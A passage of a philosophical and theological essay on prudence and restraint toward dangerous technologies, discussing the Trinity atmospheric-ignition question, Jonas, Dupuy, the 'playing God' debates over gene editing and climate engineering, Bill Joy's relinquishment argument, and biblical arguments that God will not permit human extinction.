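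The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution. For example, banning a new vaccine spares people its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower rule, which applies when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can secure safely, and face outcomes they cannot accept. Even this rule requires prudence, because someone has to judge whether a case meets those conditions.

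### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, Edward Teller feared that a fission bomb might set the air on fire. Light nuclei fuse and release energy only at enormous temperatures, which a fission bomb would produce. According to Nautilus, J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the bomb project, and asked whether the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air might burn in an ever-growing fireball.

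Teller and two colleagues wrote up the answer in August 1946, a year after the first test. The physicists had probably reasoned in much the same way before it. They compared two rates:

1. A bomb heats a region of air until nitrogen nuclei fuse, and each reaction adds energy to the region.
2. Hot electrons in the same region radiate energy away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes without heating the air nearby.
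3. The fire can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than the electrons radiate it.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists assumed a reaction rate near the highest they thought possible. They also assumed that the energy of fusion stayed where it was produced. Even under these assumptions, the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at more than a hundred billion degrees. To reach that point, a bomb would have had to heat over a thousand cubic metres of air, which no bomb then planned could do. In that much air, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, through the Compton effect.

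The report still ended with a request for more work, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans under any circumstances. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains.

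Accounts of the decision often cite a figure of three in a million, which comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, but it was slightly lower. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, notes that the physicist H. C. Dudley recalled the interview in a 1975 article. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and probably a slip. In another article, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, he writes that Compton "allegedly" told Buck the odds.

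Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected every such number. He replied to Dudley that ignition was impossible and that probabilities were irrelevant, and he told Horgan that he had been completely certain at the time of the test. By then, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists knew that a bomb could not set the atmosphere on fire. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), gives no figure either. In it, he and Oppenheimer agree that the bombs must not be made unless the calculations give a firm and reliable conclusion that they cannot explode the air or the sea. Compton wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

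Buck's figure thus rests on one second-hand report, made seventeen years after the conversation. The physics does not support it, because the calculation yields a ratio of energies, not odds. To turn that ratio into odds, someone would have had to estimate the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

The figure would also be hard to defend as a limit. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a chance of three in a million means an expected loss of 6,900 lives, far fewer than died in the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945. If the calculation includes the 10¹⁷ future lives in Riedener's example, the expected loss is 300 billion lives.

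The physicists did well on several of Aquinas's parts of prudence. They showed foresight by raising the question three years before the test. They reasoned step by step, and they were cautious, assuming the most dangerous case wherever they were unsure. Bethe was shrewd, since he quickly found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first estimate. Compton's remark about the Nazis shows that he understood what was at stake.

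The physicists who prepared the first atomic test had little past experience to draw on. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the test had carried more risk than a later hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Such extrapolations can fail badly. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb underestimated its yield because they had treated one form of lithium as nearly inert.

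Docility was also limited, since the people who checked the calculation all worked inside one secret project. Before the 1946 underwater test, an outsider, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, warned that the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He mainly feared a public backlash against science if people later learned how thin the evidence for safety had been.

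Circumspection is the part of prudence most open to doubt here. The danger that had seemed to justify the bomb was a Nazi victory, and Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test. If Bethe was right, there was no risk left to weigh by then, but if Compton really had accepted a small chance of ending the world in order to beat Hitler, he needed to reconsider whether it was still worth taking. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was less sure than Bethe. When he saw the flash, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

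### Hans Jonas and the priority of fear

Compton's rule in the memoir is that nobody may proceed without firm evidence of safety. The German-born Jewish philosopher Hans Jonas later defended a similar rule in general terms. Jonas wrote elsewhere of a God who gave up power in creating the world, but in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he grounds his ethics in metaphysics and does not require religious belief.

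Jonas argued that older ethics dealt with people who lived close together and with actions whose effects soon ended. Immanuel Kant told people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow without contradiction. But Jonas saw no contradiction in willing that the present generation live splendidly and humanity then end. He therefore proposed an imperative about effects. As Philopedia's *The Imperative of Responsibility* words it, people must act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". "Genuine" excludes a future in which people survive but have lost their freedom and their capacity for responsibility.

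Jonas defended this duty by arguing that living things have purposes and that purpose is itself good. He thought that only human beings can take responsibility, so their first responsibility is to ensure that responsible beings continue to exist. His model was a newborn baby, whose mere breathing, he thought, obliges the adults nearby to care for her. Many philosophers reply that no fact about nature can establish a duty. The baby is also an imperfect model because, unlike future generations, she already exists.

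Jonas had already treated the search for knowledge of distant effects as a moral duty in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). But the power to act exceeds the power to predict, so people will often have to choose between conflicting forecasts. When the stakes are high enough, Jonas gives the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss. A large experiment can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. Nature changes in small steps and can tolerate mistakes, while engineers make large changes. Technologies also gather momentum, so people may choose the first step freely but be forced into later ones.

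Jonas also argues that no one may gamble with the existence of humanity. He accepts that almost any action puts other people's interests at some risk. He also allows a statesman to risk a nation's existence to save it from annihilation, but never to win it a better life, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

Jonas wanted people to feel the danger as well as calculate it. People do not naturally fear for strangers who have not been born, so they have to imagine the harm and let it move them. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, asks what it could mean that someone "ought" to be afraid. He argues that Jonas meant something stronger than the claim that such fear would be fitting, useful or a mark of good character. Aquinas remarked that fear makes people take counsel, which offers a more modest defence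 of fear as something that starts deliberation but need not decide the outcome.

Many readers count Jonas as a founder of the precautionary principle, although he did not write of one. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) discusses the connection. His priority of doom has the same problem as strong versions of the principle, because anyone can invent a catastrophe that would follow from using a technology or from giving it up. If people give up genetic engineering for fear of a monstrous accident, for example, they may have no defence against a future plague. People can apply Jonas's rule only after sorting the credible prophecies from the rest, as the physicists did with Teller's. Critics have also called Jonas an authoritarian because he considered whether only a tyranny could impose the necessary sacrifices.

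### Jean-Pierre Dupuy and the prophet Jonah

A warning that prevents a disaster will look mistaken afterwards. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it deeply unjust to mock the alarmists later because nothing very bad had happened.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy developed this idea through the story of the biblical prophet Jonah, whose name in French is also "Jonas". God sends Jonah to announce the destruction of Nineveh, and Jonah runs away. When he finally delivers the message, he says the city will be destroyed in forty days and mentions no way to prevent it. The people repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious. He says he fled because he knew God was merciful and would relent. Dupuy argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe in order to prevent it faces the same predicament,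 because success will make the prediction false.

The rabbis of the Talmud defended Jonah's prophecy that Nineveh would be "overthrown" by noting that the Hebrew word can also mean "turned around", as Nineveh did when it repented. A modern forecaster could more simply add a condition, such as "unless you change course", but Dupuy thinks this is too weak. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an enlightened doomsaying", 2002), he argues that people often know a catastrophe is coming and still do not believe it. They put it out of mind while it remains one possibility among others, and they find it ordinary once it has happened.

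Dupuy's remedy is to think of the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and to act now in light of it. This is contradictory, because if the disaster is certain, nobody can prevent it. Dupuy answers that the forecast must keep a small element of chance, so that disaster lies ahead unless some accident stops it. People then try to make that accident last indefinitely.

This has some merit as advice about the imagination, since it would correct the failure of feeling that Anders described. But it is risky as a belief about the future, because someone who really thinks the end is fixed may stop trying to prevent it. The Ninevites themselves acted on a weaker belief, since their king told them to repent on the ground that God might yet change his mind.

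Jonah's story also leaves a practical problem unsolved. A predicted disaster can fail to happen because the warning was false or because people heeded it, and they can tell which only by examining how the disaster was supposed to come about. Chemists who warned about the ozone layer in the 1970s had named the reaction by which chlorine destroys ozone, so other scientists could test it.

### Virtues for people and for civilisations

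Jonas and Dupuy focus on how to treat forecasts, but the American philosopher Shannon Vallor doubts that forecasts will be good enough. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she argues that new technologies now change human life too quickly for anyone to foresee what the coming decades will demand. Fixed rules suit practices people already know, and calculating benefits requires predictions, so she looks for character traits that would serve people well in many different futures.

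Vallor draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics. All three teach that people become good by practice and need judgment to apply what they have learned. For example, the Confucian philosopher Mencius says that a man should not normally touch his sister-in-law's hand, but must pull her out if she is drowning. Confucians develop this judgment through family relationships and ritual, which Aristotle stresses much less. Buddhists train people to notice their own cravings, which could help a researcher who wants to be first. Vallor names twelve virtues, including humility, self-control, courage and care. Practical wisdom unites them, much as prudence directs the other virtues in Aquinas.

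This approach gives Buddhists and Confucians reasons for restraint from their own traditions, but the traditions disagree about what a good life is. A Buddhist who seeks release from craving and an Aristotelian who seeks excellence in civic life may want different technologies, even if both are wise. Character also takes years to form, and even an honest engineer may work for a company that rewards haste.

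In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord attributes virtues and vices to humanity as a whole. He compares humanity to an adolescent whose strength has grown faster than its wisdom and self-control. He says humanity lacks prudence when it disregards risks to its entire future, and patience when the present generation puts its own interests far above those of later ones. It lacks self-discipline when it recognises the importance of the future but still fails to act, and it would lack hope and perseverance if it gave up after a setback.

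Riedener also treats humanity as one agent, but he needs the assumption to be true because he uses it to establish guilt. Ord only needs the comparison to reveal patterns of behaviour. But the comparison obscures a difficulty that Aquinas's account makes clear. Aquinas recognised kinds of prudence for governing a kingdom, a household and an army, each of which has someone who can give orders. Humanity can take counsel through its scientists and perhaps reach a judgment, but it has no one who can perform the act of command. Treaties are the closest substitute, but states can withdraw from them.

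### When prudence requires speed

Opponents of restraint point out that caution has its own dangers. People die waiting for a cure. A world that gave up rockets and nuclear explosives might be unable to deflect an asteroid. If careful developers stop, careless ones may build the technology first. Aquinas gives this objection some support. He repeats Aristotle's maxim that a person should be slow in taking counsel and quick in carrying it out, and he values shrewdness because people must sometimes act without warning.

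The maxim also supports the other side. A government that has decided on a safeguard should install it quickly, and can do so while still deliberating about the technology. Deliberating quickly needs a stronger justification, such as an emergency that leaves no time to think.

Defenders of restraint can add that a delayed benefit usually still arrives, whereas extinction is permanent. This holds for humanity as a whole, but not for patients who die during the delay, so their deaths should count in deciding how long to wait. The argument fails when delay could itself lead to extinction, as it might with an approaching asteroid. Jonas's ban on staking humanity gives no guidance in that case because every option puts humanity at risk, so people have to compare the probabilities.

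Justifying work on a dangerous technology by pointing to a rival's progress relies on facts that can change. American physicists hurried to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one, which was a reasonable fear given what they knew in 1942. But Inside Science reports that Germany had mostly given up its attempt by that year, largely for logistical reasons. In late 1944, Allied investigators found strong evidence that no German bomb was coming. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned this, but almost all his colleagues stayed and kept working towards the bomb test.

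## Pride, forbidden knowledge and playing God

In 1954 Oppenheimer gave one reason why work on the bomb had continued. When scientists see something "technically sweet", he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. Christian moralists had long called this temptation pride or curiosity.

In Genesis, the serpent tells Eve that eating from the tree of knowledge will make her like God. Aquinas still held, in his discussion of curiosity, that knowing the truth is good in itself, but that people can seek it wrongly. They may study in order to do evil or to feel superior, or they may take on questions beyond their ability and fall into error. He forbade learning the future from demons, but otherwise he objected mostly to people's motives and methods rather than the subjects they studied.

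Modern critics are more likely to accuse scientists of "playing God". The phrase can express at least four claims:

- The decision belongs to God, and no human being may take it.
- People do not know enough to control what they are doing.
- The action crosses a boundary that God or nature has set.
- The people who decide answer to nobody, although their decision affects everyone.

### What each claim supports

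Riedener's argument from humility relies on the claim that no benefit can justify people making a decision that belongs to God. Unbelievers cannot accept this claim, and believers still have to say which decisions God has kept for himself. In an essay on suicide published after his death, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that if God alone may decide when people die, then prolonging life is as wrong as ending it, and even a man who turns aside a falling stone is making a decision that belongs to God. A Christian can reply that God has entrusted people with healing but not with destruction. That may be right, but it needs support from scripture or moral argument.

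Anyone can accept that people sometimes know too little to act safely. Their ignorance is a strong reason for restraint when a mistake would be huge and permanent, but this reason weakens as they learn more.

The naturalness of a boundary is harder to use as a reason for restraint, since smallpox is natural and the vaccine against it is artificial. An unbeliever might still suspect that an arrangement that has lasted millions of years does something useful, and ask for evidence before anyone changes it. But that worry is about unknown consequences rather than naturalness.

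The complaint about accountability does not depend on religious belief either. It supports waiting until the people affected have some control over the decision, but it would not rule out a technology they had approved.

### Genetic engineering: the 1980 letter and *Splicing Life*

On 16 June 1980 the United States Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium engineered to break down oil. Four days later three religious leaders wrote to President Carter. They were Claire Randall of the National Council of Churches, Rabbi Bernard Mandelbaum of the Synagogue Council of America and Bishop Thomas Kelly of the United States Catholic Conference. *Splicing Life* (1982), a report by the President's Commission, includes their letter in an appendix.

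The three wrote that "those who would play God will be tempted as never before", but they wrote little about God's authority in the rest of the letter, and most of their arguments did not depend on belief in God. They asked who would control the experiments, who would benefit and who would bear the harm. They doubted that companies would put safety before profit. They also pointed out that living things reproduce, so nobody could recall a harmful organism the way governments had withdrawn harmful chemicals. They asked for a public inquiry, new patent rules and international guidelines, but not a ban.

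The Commission, which advised the government on medical ethics, agreed that no agency was properly overseeing the field. It invited the three organisations to appoint scholars to explain what was specifically religious about their concern. None of these scholars thought gene splicing was wrong in itself. They said people have a duty to use their God-given powers for human benefit and must answer for the results.

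The Commission then examined the phrase "playing God". It thought people use the phrase partly to express awe at how much scientists now understand. The Commission found it too broad as an objection to interfering with nature, because eyeglasses and heart surgery also change what would otherwise have happened. Humans cannot break the laws of nature, and some religious thinkers hold that only God can, by a miracle. On their view, it would be arrogant to believe that a scientist could play God in this sense. Crossing the line between species did not seem wrong in itself to the Commission, since that would make breeding mules wrong too. In its view, evolution also has no plan for people to disobey, and a trait that helps a species in one environment may kill it in another.

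The Commission kept the warning about ignorance, which it called the "rational kernel" of the phrase "playing God". It took seriously the danger that engineered hybrids that can breed might multiply a mistake beyond human control, and the danger that someone might create partly human creatures to use as slaves.

This analysis is convincing about natural boundaries. It is less conclusive about God's authority, because the Commission had heard from scholars chosen by three organisations, and other believers might have answered differently. In January 1983 a writer in The Christian Science Monitor complained in *Gene splicing* that congressional hearings on the report had dealt with how to proceed and not with whether to.

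### The 1983 resolution

In June 1983 a larger group of religious leaders asked Congress to prohibit changes to the human germline, meaning the genes in eggs, sperm and early embryos that pass to later generations. Jeremy Rifkin, an author who campaigned against genetic engineering, wrote their resolution. According to Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering*, the signers ranged from the conservative preacher Jerry Falwell to Jim Wallis of the left-leaning Sojourners. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) counts 51 religious leaders and theologians and six scientists as signers, but *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (Hilts, 1983) reported about 75.

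Part of the case against germline engineering was about extinction. CGS, an American group that follows genetic technologies, quotes the signers as calling it a threat to "the preservation of the human species as we know it". The signers wanted people to oppose it as bravely as they had opposed nuclear extinction. Rifkin argued that the species depends on genetic diversity and that tampering with it might end the human race. The Commission had already discussed a version of this worry. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, so removing every copy could do harm where malaria is common. But changing the genes of a few families would barely affect the diversity of billions of people. Rifkin's argument is a reason to watch very widespread use, but the comparison with nuclear war greatly overstates the danger.

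The signers also held that no individual or group may decide for the whole species. The biologist David Baltimore replied that leaving genes alone also harms people, and asked why clergy would "subject future children to torture, deformity and idiocy". He agreed that nobody was technically ready to alter the germline, and he favoured a commission to monitor the science.

Rifkin's third argument was that there is no logical place to stop. If doctors cure diabetes by changing genes, he asked, why would they not go on to short sight and left-handedness? Supporters who had signed the same text disagreed about what it should forbid, and some thought it was possible to stop at curing disease. Rabbi Wolfe Kelman, who headed the association of Conservative rabbis, told Hilts that curing a known disease would outweigh other considerations, and a spokesman for Falwell's organisation also accepted cures.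 James Draper, president of the Southern Baptist Convention, rejected even those and said that genetic engineering was "just an area man doesn't need to get into".

### What followed, and where germline editing stands

The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had its committee on recombinant DNA review genetic treatments. Walters and his co-authors recount that three members of a working group drafted the committee's position over lunch on 1 April 1985. The committee would consider treatments that changed only the patient's body cells, but it would "not, at present, entertain proposals" to alter the germline. This policy lasted until the committee's oversight ended in 2019, and it bound only researchers with federal money. Since 2016, however, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from acknowledging any application to make heritable changes.

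The 1980 letter prompted the report that led to public review. The effect of the 1983 resolution is harder to establish, because scientists had their own technical reasons to wait. Churches also came to speak of waiting. The World Council of Churches (1989) proposed a ban on germline experiments "at the present time".

The time for restraint may be running out. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an experiment in which scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. According to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026), the New York company Origin Genomics hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

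Ignorance is still a good reason to hold back. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that scientists can test a few cells of an embryo, but would have to destroy it to check them all. If the untested cells are unedited and develop into the liver, an edit meant to prevent liver disease may fail. Most couples at risk can already choose an unaffected embryo through IVF, so editing would offer something new only in very rare cases. No country's law explicitly permits heritable editing.

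According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that scientists may be able to make such edits reversible, and that this weakens the case for prohibition. Reversibility would partly answer the 1980 letter's point about recall, although it would come too late for a child whom the first edit had harmed. It would not address accountability. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international rules to provide that accountability before anyone uses the technique in clinics.

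### Climate engineering

Climate engineering means deliberately altering the climate to counteract global warming, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere so that less sunlight reaches the ground. Kevin O'Brien and Forrest Clingerman (2014), two American scholars of religion, observe that both sides of the debate talk about playing God. The environmental writer Mark Lynas, who wanted more research, said that "playing God is good for the planet."

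Clingerman and O'Brien (2014) say that religion belongs in this debate because it shapes how most people see their place in the world, can support or challenge scientists' authority, and offers stories and a moral vocabulary. These are reasons to listen to religious people, but they don't settle the debate. In an essay in *Zygon*, Clingerman finds that theological positions range from clear condemnation to cautious acceptance.

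Psalm 115 gives the earth to human beings but keeps the heavens for God, and many other religions also put the sky under divine control. A believer who objects to climate engineering on these grounds should also object to coal power stations, which already change the atmosphere. The believer could answer that power companies never set out to control the climate, whereas climate engineers would. That is a real difference in ambition, but it does not show that the deliberate change would do more harm.

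The theologian Laura Hartman writes in *Climate Engineering and the Playing God Critique* (2017) that the accusation of playing God is easy to discredit logically, and that in some circumstances people perhaps ought to play God. She treats the phrase as a symbol that expresses nostalgia for a clear division between the human and the natural, and raises doubts about the virtue of those who would engineer the climate. Christians count sloth as a sin as well as pride, and people who could protect the poor from extreme heat but cannot be bothered to look into it may be guilty of sloth.

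The objections about ignorance and accountability are stronger. The particles would fall out of the air within a year or two, so a short trial would be reversible. After decades of use, though, a sudden stop would bring back the suppressed warming within a few years. A single rich country could probably afford the whole scheme and might alter rainfall in countries that had never agreed to it. In 2021 Harvard scientists planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden to test equipment for a later experiment. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. The flight would have been harmless, but the Saami's complaint about who was deciding was sound, and would have been even if they had shared the scientists' view of nature.

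### Bill Joy and the case for giving up knowledge

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in 2000 that people should give up some research altogether. His essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", dealt with genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. These technologies could produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit.
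2. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but these technologies may require little more than knowledge. Small groups could therefore cause mass destruction.
3. Defences would come too late or be dangerous themselves.
4. The only realistic choice is to stop developing the most dangerous technologies, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy called this relinquishment. He cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to the 1972 treaty. He wanted inspections to verify compliance, and he wanted scientists to swear an oath not to work on weapons of mass destruction.

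The argument so far does not depend on religion. Joy turned to the Dalai Lama's *Ethics for the New Millennium* when he asked what people would live for if they gave up some of their ambitions. He took from it that people depend on one another and should feel responsible for everyone, and that neither wealth nor the power of knowledge makes them happy. Buddhism has no creator god whose place scientists could usurp, so these ideas give a different reason for restraint. But they do not establish Joy's conclusion, because someone can believe that science will not make people happy and still want it to continue. The Dalai Lama holds both views, and has met regularly with scientists since 1987.

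The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that only a totalitarian state could enforce such a broad ban. He said it would also deprive sick people of treatments and leave the work to the least scrupulous. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about technology and society, thought Joy had overlooked how society responds to new technologies. Protesters and regulators had already slowed nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled John Milton's 1644 argument against licensing books, that removing the means of sin also removes the means of virtue. The comparison is limited because people can't reject an infection as they can a bad book.

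The history of biological weapons gives Joy less support than he hoped, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Kurzweil accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a ban on tiny machines that could replicate in the wild. So the two men mainly disagreed about how much to give up, and the answer depends on whether anyone can separate dangerous research from useful research.

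In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* recommended that nobody create "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, which could spread through people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had once hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. The group would reconsider only given compelling evidence of safety, and its proposal would leave nearly all biological research unrestricted.

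### Human beings as co-creators

Many religious thinkers believe that God wants people to make things. In a rabbinic story, a Roman governor asks Rabbi Akiva whether God's works or human works are finer. Akiva sets ears of wheat beside loaves of bread and prefers the bread. On this view, God has left the world unfinished and people are supposed to work on it.

The golem, an artificial man, is an extreme case of this idea. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who finds that the man cannot speak and tells him to return to dust. Just before this, Rava says that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and nobody in the passage accuses him of pride. The golem of Prague comes from a much later legend, in which its maker, Rabbi Loew, has to stop it when it runs wild. The Commission cited this legend as a warning that people who try to extend their control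 may lose it.

A thirteenth-century kabbalistic text comes closer to the modern worry. The prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man with the words "God is truth" on his forehead. The man scrapes away one Hebrew letter, leaving "God is dead". He explains that once people can make a man, others will admire the makers and forget God. Jeremiah unmakes him and concludes that people should study these things to know the creator's power, but not carry them out. Joy, by contrast, feared that once the knowledge existed, somebody would be sure to use it.

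The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner calls human beings "created co-creators". As creatures, they depend on God and did not choose the conditions of their existence, but they are free to help shape the future. Ted Peters, another Lutheran, applied this idea to genetics in *Playing God?* (1997). He argues that the accusation of playing God comes more from the Greek myth of Prometheus, whom Zeus punished for stealing fire, than from the Bible, and that nothing in Christian doctrine makes DNA more sacred than the rest of nature. In his view, God is still creating and the world is not yet what God intends, so Christians should not treat the present human genome as final. Peters therefore opposes permanently ruling out germline changes, though he wants people to guard against injustice and overconfidence.

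Peters has a good answer to the claim that genes are off limits simply because God made them, but his view is much less useful for deciding what to make. Pope John Paul II also taught that human work shares in the creator's activity. In October 1982 he welcomed gene splicing to treat disease but condemned experiments on human embryos, which are probably the only route to the germline changes that Peters would leave open. A co-creator can also be careless, and anyone given a share in God's work has a particular reason not to destroy it.

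### When the charge of pride is justified

After an earthquake shook Boston in 1755, the minister Thomas Prince suggested that the city's many new lightning rods had caused it by drawing electricity into the ground. He added that nobody could escape the mighty hand of God. John Winthrop, a professor at Harvard, showed that the physics was wrong. That left only the complaint that people were protecting themselves in a new way. An accusation of pride shows only that a technology is new if it would apply equally to something the accuser already accepts, such as a roof.

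He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, deserved the accusation. He said he wanted to protect them from HIV, although doctors already had a safe way to prevent infection from the father. Wits University notes that there is still no proof the edit works. He worked in secret, and a Chinese court found that he and his colleagues had forged the ethical approval. Someone who thinks germline editing may be right one day can still condemn him, because he claimed more knowledge than he had and avoided the people who could have stopped him.

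Secrecy, overconfidence and contempt for outside criticism are therefore good evidence of pride, and they make an accident more likely. They do not indicate how bad the accident would be, and modest people can also build dangerous things. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made an honest mistake about lithium, and the fallout was still dangerous.

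## The argument that God will not allow human extinction

Some believers think God would prevent any mistake large enough to kill everyone. They base this on his promise to Noah, his purpose in creating and redeeming human beings, or the Second Coming.

### The promise to Noah

After the flood, in Genesis 8:21–22, God vows never again to destroy all living creatures. He adds that seedtime and harvest, summer and winter, day and night will continue as long as the earth endures. In Genesis 9:11 he promises that the waters of a flood will never again destroy all life. The argument runs:

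1. God promised never again to destroy all living creatures.
2. God keeps his promises and has the power to do so.
3. Human-made extinction would break this promise.
4. God will therefore not allow human-made extinction.

Representative John Shimkus, an Illinois Republican, argued along these lines on 25 March 2009, at a congressional hearing on adapting to climate change. According to the transcript in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Preparing for Climate Change* (2012), he read out the verses from Genesis 8 and called them the infallible word of God. He then read from Matthew 24, where angels gather God's chosen people at the end of history, and concluded that "Man will not destroy this earth." He also made secular arguments. He thought the air had held about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the age of the dinosaurs, compared with 388 in 2009, and he blamed clean-air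 laws for closing coal mines in his state.

In November 2010 Shimkus sought the chairmanship of the full committee, which oversees energy and air quality. RootsAction's *'God Won't Allow Global Warming'* reports that he told Politico he still believed God had said a flood would not destroy the earth. Salon's *And God said to Noah* (2010) remarked that quoting scripture at hearings was less funny now that one of the people doing it might run the committee. Fred Upton of Michigan got the post.

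Shimkus drew a conclusion about what human beings will not do from a vow in Genesis that covers only God's own actions. A writer in the Jewish Journal, who also believed the Bible to be infallible, replied that God could keep his vow while man-made climate change did the damage. Shimkus's inference holds only if whatever people do is also God's act, and Calvin's account of providence comes close to this view. But on Aquinas's account of secondary causes, God may permit people to do something that he has promised not to do himself.

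The context of the vow supports the second reading. Between the promises in chapters 8 and 9, God forbids murder and says he will demand an account of every human life, which treats people as able to kill and responsible for it. The rabbis of the Talmud also saw limits in a promise about floods. In one passage, Pharaoh's advisers recommend drowning the Israelite babies because God punishes in kind and has sworn not to send another flood, so he could not punish the Egyptians with water. The rabbis answer that God swore only not to flood the whole world, or else that he did not bring the water to the Egyptians, who rode into the sea themselves. In the New Testament, the second letter of Peter recalls the flood and then warns that the present heavens and earth are being kept for fire.

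Humans could also go extinct without all life ending. If an engineered virus killed every person and nothing else, animals would survive and the seasons would continue, so neither verse would be false. A defender can reply that God made the covenant with Noah's descendants "for all generations to come", which suggests that there will be descendants. In Jeremiah 31, God makes a clearer promise about people, that Israel will cease to be a nation only if the fixed order of sun, moon and stars fails. But the Nazis murdered six million Jews, including people who trusted that promise, so even a promise that a people will survive gives its members little protection.

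This limit matters most for Shimkus's use of the argument. Nobody at the hearing had predicted the end of the earth. The chairman, Edward Markey, had mentioned the Maldives going under the sea and a United Nations projection that harvests from rain-fed farming in parts of Africa could fall by half. Both could happen without breaking the promise. Genesis later describes a seven-year famine, so the promise that harvests will continue cannot mean a harvest in every country every year. The flood left eight people alive. If a catastrophe today spared the same number, about one person in a billion, humanity would not be extinct.

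Bishop Callon Holloway, a Lutheran who spoke for the National Council of Churches at the same hearing, also cited Genesis. He began with the command to till and keep the earth, and asked Congress to help poor countries adapt.

### A world designed to be stable

E. Calvin Beisner also testified that day. He founded the Cornwall Alliance, an American Christian group that opposes most climate regulation. He argued from God's wisdom rather than from a promise. Atheists, he said, see the earth as a product of chance and therefore as fragile, whereas the Bible presents it as the work of a wise God who sustains it. Such an earth would be resilient, and small disturbances would not set off a catastrophic chain of reactions.

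The alliance put this into *An Evangelical Declaration on Global Warming*, released on 3 December 2009, shortly before the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen. The signers call the earth and its ecosystems "robust, resilient, self-regulating, and self-correcting", a passage that the blog post *Imago Dei is More than "Dominion"* (2009) quotes and criticises. They treat recent warming as one of many natural cycles. Baptist News Global reported that the group questioned the science and economics of climate policy as well as its theology, and warned that higher energy prices would hurt the poor. DW, the German broadcaster, traces the group back to an earlier declaration in 2000.

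In 2014 the alliance issued another declaration, which the energy blog MasterResource reprinted. It cites Genesis 8:21–22 as evidence that the earth is resilient. But the signers now conceded that ignorant or malicious people could do some damage, and claimed only that natural systems were more likely to correct the damage than to magnify it. Scientists can check this claim about probabilities. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker water that absorbs more sunlight. Both effects magnify the warming.

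The theological premise does not support the conclusion either. Christians who believe God designed the earth usually believe he designed the human body, which also heals itself and regulates its temperature. Yet a tiny dose of botulinum toxin can kill it. Good design therefore does not protect a system against every small cause, and it protects even less against people trying to defeat it, such as the makers of a biological weapon.

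### God's purpose for human beings

The second argument appeals to God's reasons for making people at all:

1. God made human beings in his image, to know him, and sent Christ to redeem them.
2. God is sovereign, so his purposes cannot fail.
3. If humanity died out, this purpose would fail.
4. God will therefore not allow humanity to die out.

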